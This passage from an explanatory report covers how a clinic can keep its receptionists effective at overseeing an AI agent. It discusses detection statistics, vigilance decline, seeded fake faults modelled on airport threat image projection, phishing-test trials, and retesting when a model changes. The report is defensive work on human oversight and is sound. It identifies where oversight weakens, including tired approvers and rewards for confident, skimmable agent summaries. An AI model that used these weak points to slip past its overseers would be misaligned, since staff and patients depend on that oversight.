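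d′ = *z*(share of faults refused) − *z*(share of proper actions refused)

In this formula, *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

The people in Yan's experiment who judged every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and refused 5.9% of the proper actions. The two values of *z* are 0.24 and −1.56, so d-prime is about 1.8. This can be compared with three invented overseers:

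| Overseer | Faults refused | Proper actions refused | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan's group | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 |
| More cautious, equally skilled | 82% | 18% | 1.8 |
| Refuses nearly everything | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Approves nearly everything | 5% | 5% | 0 |

The overseer who refuses nearly everything has the best record on faults and no ability to tell them from good work. (The formula can't handle exactly 100%, so testers substitute a slightly lower figure.)

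Which of the first two overseers is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If six of the clinic's 60 daily prompts are for actions that should be refused, the more cautious overseer would stop about one more of them each day, but would also refuse six or seven more legitimate requests. That may be worthwhile for emails but not for small refunds.

D-prime also helps show whether a change has made people better at the task or just warier. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues on what a prompt displays, d-prime rose from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the best prompt, so the extra facts seem to have made people better at telling the requests apart.

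D-prime assumes that good and bad cases vary equally in how suspicious they look, which may be false. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) tested 71 professional airport screeners twice, once with threats in half the bags and once with threats in one bag in eight. Their d-prime was higher when threats were rarer, which Buser considers an artefact, because people are unlikely to get better at detecting threats when there are fewer of them. The clinic should compare d-prime only between tests with the same share of faults.

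### Why people miss more after the course

People who watch for occasional signals tend to detect fewer of them as time passes. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces this finding to laboratory studies that Mackworth began publishing in 1948. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a 15% fall in detection within 30 minutes on a monotonous task. Psychologists still disagree about the cause, according to *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026).

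The decline is less certain in work that requires a decision on every item, as reading logs does. EU rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of viewing X-ray images at a time. When Buser had screeners work for an hour in a laboratory, they detected threats as well at the end as at the beginning, with or without breaks, though those without breaks reported more distress. In a four-month study at an airport, screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a stretch, and their detection fell with time only when they had to check many images per minute. For the clinic, this suggests that rushing through the logs may do more harm than reading them for half an hour without a break.

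The rarity of faults is probably a bigger problem. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many threats when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. When threats are rare, people mostly become quicker to decide that nothing is there. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, this lowers both hits and false alarms, and people also look at fewer of the objects in each image. Rarity affects trained radiologists and airport staff too.

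Telling people how rare faults are isn't enough to produce this effect. Buser's screeners knew the share of threats in advance, but how readily they reported one kept shifting over roughly the first 20 minutes as they experienced that share. Receptionists who leave a course where 20% of the runs were faulty will therefore probably start out suspicious and drift towards approving. A test on the last day of the course would overstate how many of the faults they catch in an ordinary month.

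Most remedies for missing rare targets have had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that helped people detect more rare targets was giving them short bursts of searching with frequent targets and feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

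People's minds also wander when a machine does most of the work. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews a simulator study in which pilots who had more automation and nothing to do thought about unrelated matters instead of planning the flight ahead. A receptionist has plenty of work, but much of it is unrelated to the agent.

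### Whether overseeing wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues go further than the vigilance research, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer" by gradually destroying the abilities it depends on. Someone who approves appointments all day instead of arranging them loses the practice that would help them recognise a bad one. They also have fewer occasions to look for evidence or question a conclusion. As their judgement weakens, they rely on the agent more.

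Approvals from tired people could also create a feedback loop, because developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired people approve anything that sounds confident, developers may end up rewarding agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful checking even less likely.

The paper builds its argument from other people's research and contains no new measurements. Some steps in the argument have evidence behind them. People over-rely on fluent AI output, and software developers have described how hard it is to stay engaged while supervising agents. The evidence for other steps is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity, but writing an essay is a different task from overseeing an agent, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how many faults someone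 misses. They cite no study that followed the same overseers for months and showed that overseeing agents had made them worse at catching errors. Yu and colleagues did follow code reviewers over time, but could not rule out that the agents had improved.

They discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, as users did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that the person has to follow and authorise. The distinction is fair, but it only shows why adapting may be harder, not that people will fail to adapt.

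The clinic doesn't need to settle this. If staff do an hour of the agent's work by hand each month, they will at least keep the skills they need when the agent is switched off. Testing them regularly on equally difficult cases would also show whether they are getting worse.

### Fake threats in airport baggage

A seeded test case is a harmless fake fault slipped into real work to see whether anyone catches it. Airports have used such cases for years in a system called threat image projection. The X-ray machine inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag, typically in 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener examines the same bag again without the fake image.

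Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at one European airport to find out how many events it takes to distinguish a good screener from a poor one. They measured this as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. A common minimum is 0.7, or 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person.

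It took about 100 events per screener to reach 0.7 while the test remained hard enough. Averaged over all four years, it took 125 events to reach 0.7 and 214 to reach 0.8. The numbers rose because screeners were catching more than 90% of the fakes by the end, and a test that nearly everyone passes can't separate people. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes *k* times as long:

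new reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If 100 cases give a reliability (*r*) of 0.7, then 20 cases (*k* = 0.2) give about 0.32. On a 20-fault test, roughly two thirds of the variation in receptionists' scores could therefore be luck. This is only a rough guide, because receptionists may differ from one another more or less than screeners do.

The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners found the item in 79% of 1,184 tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on fake threats had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. But screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so someone who scores 90% on seeded cases may catch less than 90% of real threats.

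This is good evidence that seeded cases can measure performance, but not that they improve it, because the airport had no comparison group working without them. Detection of the fakes rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger point out in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some fakes also look artificial. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people screen. The clinic could have two people read the logs of actions with the most serious consequences.

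### Phishing tests at work

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. The hospital trial by Ho and colleagues is one of the best tests of whether this works. The researchers randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group that saw only an error message after clicking. Over eight months in 2023, employees received one fake email a month from a set of ten.

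Training lowered the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points, but the choice of email made far more difference. A fake notice about their Outlook password got 1.8% of recipients to click, while one about a change to the vacation policy got 30.8%. By the end, 56% of employees had failed at least once.

The effect was small partly because only people who failed saw any training, and they mostly ignored it. About a tenth of staff failed in a typical month, and someone who avoided one email could still fail on the next. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed 24% of them.

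People who completed an interactive exercise, with questions to answer, were 19% less likely to fail later than those who saw one and didn't complete it. This may be partly because careful people are more likely to finish exercises. However, people who completed a page of plain text were no less likely to fail, so Ho and colleagues doubt that carefulness explains the whole difference.

An earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), had a worse result. In the half of the workforce shown a training page after clicking, 801 people went on to fail at least twice, compared with 647 in the other half. A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found small improvements, but in Ho and colleagues' summary, trained people did no better than people who only received emails warning of consequences for failing again. Much of the benefit may therefore come from being reminded that the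 threat exists.

### What carries over to agents

The warning about difficulty applies most directly here. If receptionists catch 60% of seeded faults in March and 85% in June, they may have improved, or the June cases may have been easier. The hospital needed a control group to tell which. A clinic with a handful of receptionists can't have one, but it can set aside ten cases and split them into two sets of five. Half the staff take the first set in March and the second in June, and the other half take them in the reverse order.

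The phishing trials are also a reason not to respond to a missed fault by showing staff a web page. They give less reason to doubt the course itself. The hospital employees were trying to get through their email, and security was a distraction, while a receptionist who opens an approval prompt has been asked to judge it. The clinic's exercises also give staff repeated practice with feedback, which is closer to what the Berlin students had than the advice on the phishing pages was.

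Airport screeners and clinic staff who review an agent's actions both make many similar decisions and rarely see a real fault. But a gun is prohibited in every bag, while whether an agent should delete a calendar entry depends on the circumstances, so someone who knows the clinic has to write each test case. Airports draw on about 1,000 stored images, and a clinic might be able to write 50 cases.

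Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever meet fake threats may also assume a bag is safe once the machine reports no fake in it. At the clinic, a receptionist who refuses a request and gets no "this was a test" message should treat the missing message as a reason to investigate.

### A maintenance plan for the clinic

The plan below assumes that three receptionists share 60 prompts a day and that 30 logs are read each week. The frequencies are judgements, informed by research where it exists.

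| When | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone approves requests alone | A test of 20 faulty and 40 sound requests, with at least 16 faults caught and no more than 4 sound requests refused | Identifies people who have misunderstood the job or refuse everything |
| Every day | Two seeded prompts | About 3% of prompts, similar to airports |
| Every week | One seeded log | About 3% of the logs read |
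| Every month | Ten minutes of practice with frequent faults and immediate feedback, and an hour of the agent's work done by hand | Bursts of frequent targets helped in the laboratory, and manual work keeps skills in use |
| Every three months | A review of results for the whole desk, and new cases to replace any that everyone catches | Easy or familiar cases stop measuring anything |

Staff practice monthly because the effects of training may fade quickly. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people's gains on security quizzes were gone after four to five months, and one in which they were gone after a month.

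Two seeded prompts a day add up to about 130 in three months. If the receptionists together catch 104 of them (80%), their true catch rate is probably between 72% and 86%, which is precise enough for the clinic to notice a serious decline. Each receptionist would see only about 43 in that time, and would need seven months to reach 100 and well over a year to reach 214. The clinic should therefore use the results to assess the receptionists as a group, not to rank them individually.

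Seeded prompts must be harmless whatever staff decide. The supplier must make sure that the software discards a fake request if staff approve it, and that the screen shows straight away that it was a test, so that nobody phones a patient to apologise for a mistake that had no effect. If the fake replaced a real request, the real one must reappear for a decision. A supplier that can't guarantee this should not seed live prompts, and the clinic can use seeded logs and monthly practice instead.

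Seeding mostly measures how many faults staff catch. To estimate how many proper actions they refuse, the practice manager can look through a week's refusals each month and count those that should have gone ahead.

Staff can reasonably read logs for 30 minutes at a time, away from the phone and with no more than six logs. Buser suggests that airports could consider extending screening sessions to 30–40 minutes. Prompts, by contrast, arrive about once every eight minutes, so nobody watches continuously. The clinic can divide the day so that each receptionist handles prompts for about a third of it.

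### Retesting after a change

Nobody appears to have studied when overseers need retesting after a change to an agent. The Berlin experiments give some reason to do it, because practice on one type of failure did not protect people against another, and a new model may fail in new ways. A reasonable set of rules would be:

| Change | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | The supplier runs it on 30 old messages in the test copy, an experienced receptionist reads the logs, and staff retake the 60-request test with new cases | Read twice as many logs for two weeks |
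| Wider permissions | Staff practise on two faults that the new permission makes possible | Seed one such fault within a week |
| Narrower permissions | Staff learn what the agent can no longer do | Look for refusals in the log, and what the agent did next |
| New screens or controls | Staff repeat the drill on stopping the agent | Ask staff what they find confusing |

A rare fault can easily be absent from thirty messages, so the extra log reading matters. The clinic also needs to know when the model has changed, so its contract should require the supplier to give notice of a new model, and the log should record which version carried out each run.

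### When someone fails

A few misses are weak evidence of poor performance, because someone who catches 80% of faults will still miss three or more out of ten about a third of the time. Before doing anything about the person, the manager should find out whether colleagues missed the same case, whether the screen showed the information needed to catch it, and how busy the desk was at the time. If most colleagues missed it, the software or the course is probably at fault.

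If one person keeps missing the same type of fault, it makes sense for them to practise that type with the trainer for half an hour and try new cases a week later. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test case could also trigger a break or a move to other work. Someone who still misses serious faults should stop approving requests alone, though they may be good at reading logs. The clinic should treat this as a change of duties, not a punishment, since most receptionists didn't apply for a job overseeing software.

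Someone who failed the first test by refusing too many requests needs different help. They may not know what the agent is allowed to do, or they may expect to be blamed for a wrong approval but not for a delay.

### Tests that feel like traps

Seeded cases involve deceiving colleagues, who may resent it. The evidence on how employees react to phishing tests is mixed. Ho and colleagues cite interview studies in which employees viewed the tests favourably, as a chance to learn and stay alert. The employees had volunteered for these interviews, so people who disliked the tests may have stayed away. Ho and colleagues also cite studies that found increased stress, lower confidence in one's own ability, and fatigue from constant warnings.

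A receptionist who feels tricked may spoil the results by refusing anything unusual or by warning colleagues about that day's fake. Mitchell and colleagues' concern about workplace surveillance also applies to seeded cases. They also mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people try to hit it. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on fake threats, but with the clinic's numbers, a bonus would mostly reward luck.

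The hospital in Ho's trial told employees that their results would not affect their employment. The clinic should make the same promise in writing and let each person see their own results. Before the first seeded case, it should tell staff that such cases exist and roughly how many to expect. The manager needs to see individual misses to arrange practice, but should keep them out of appraisals and delete the records after a few months.

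Cases should also be fair. If nobody could have found a fault from the records on the screen, staff learn only that the test is rigged. Cases should not exploit private worries, for example with a fake email about a receptionist's own sick leave. Receptionists can help to write the cases, as long as they aren't tested on their own, and anyone should be able to challenge a case. The practice manager should take the tests as well, including an occasional seeded escalation to check whether anyone answers.
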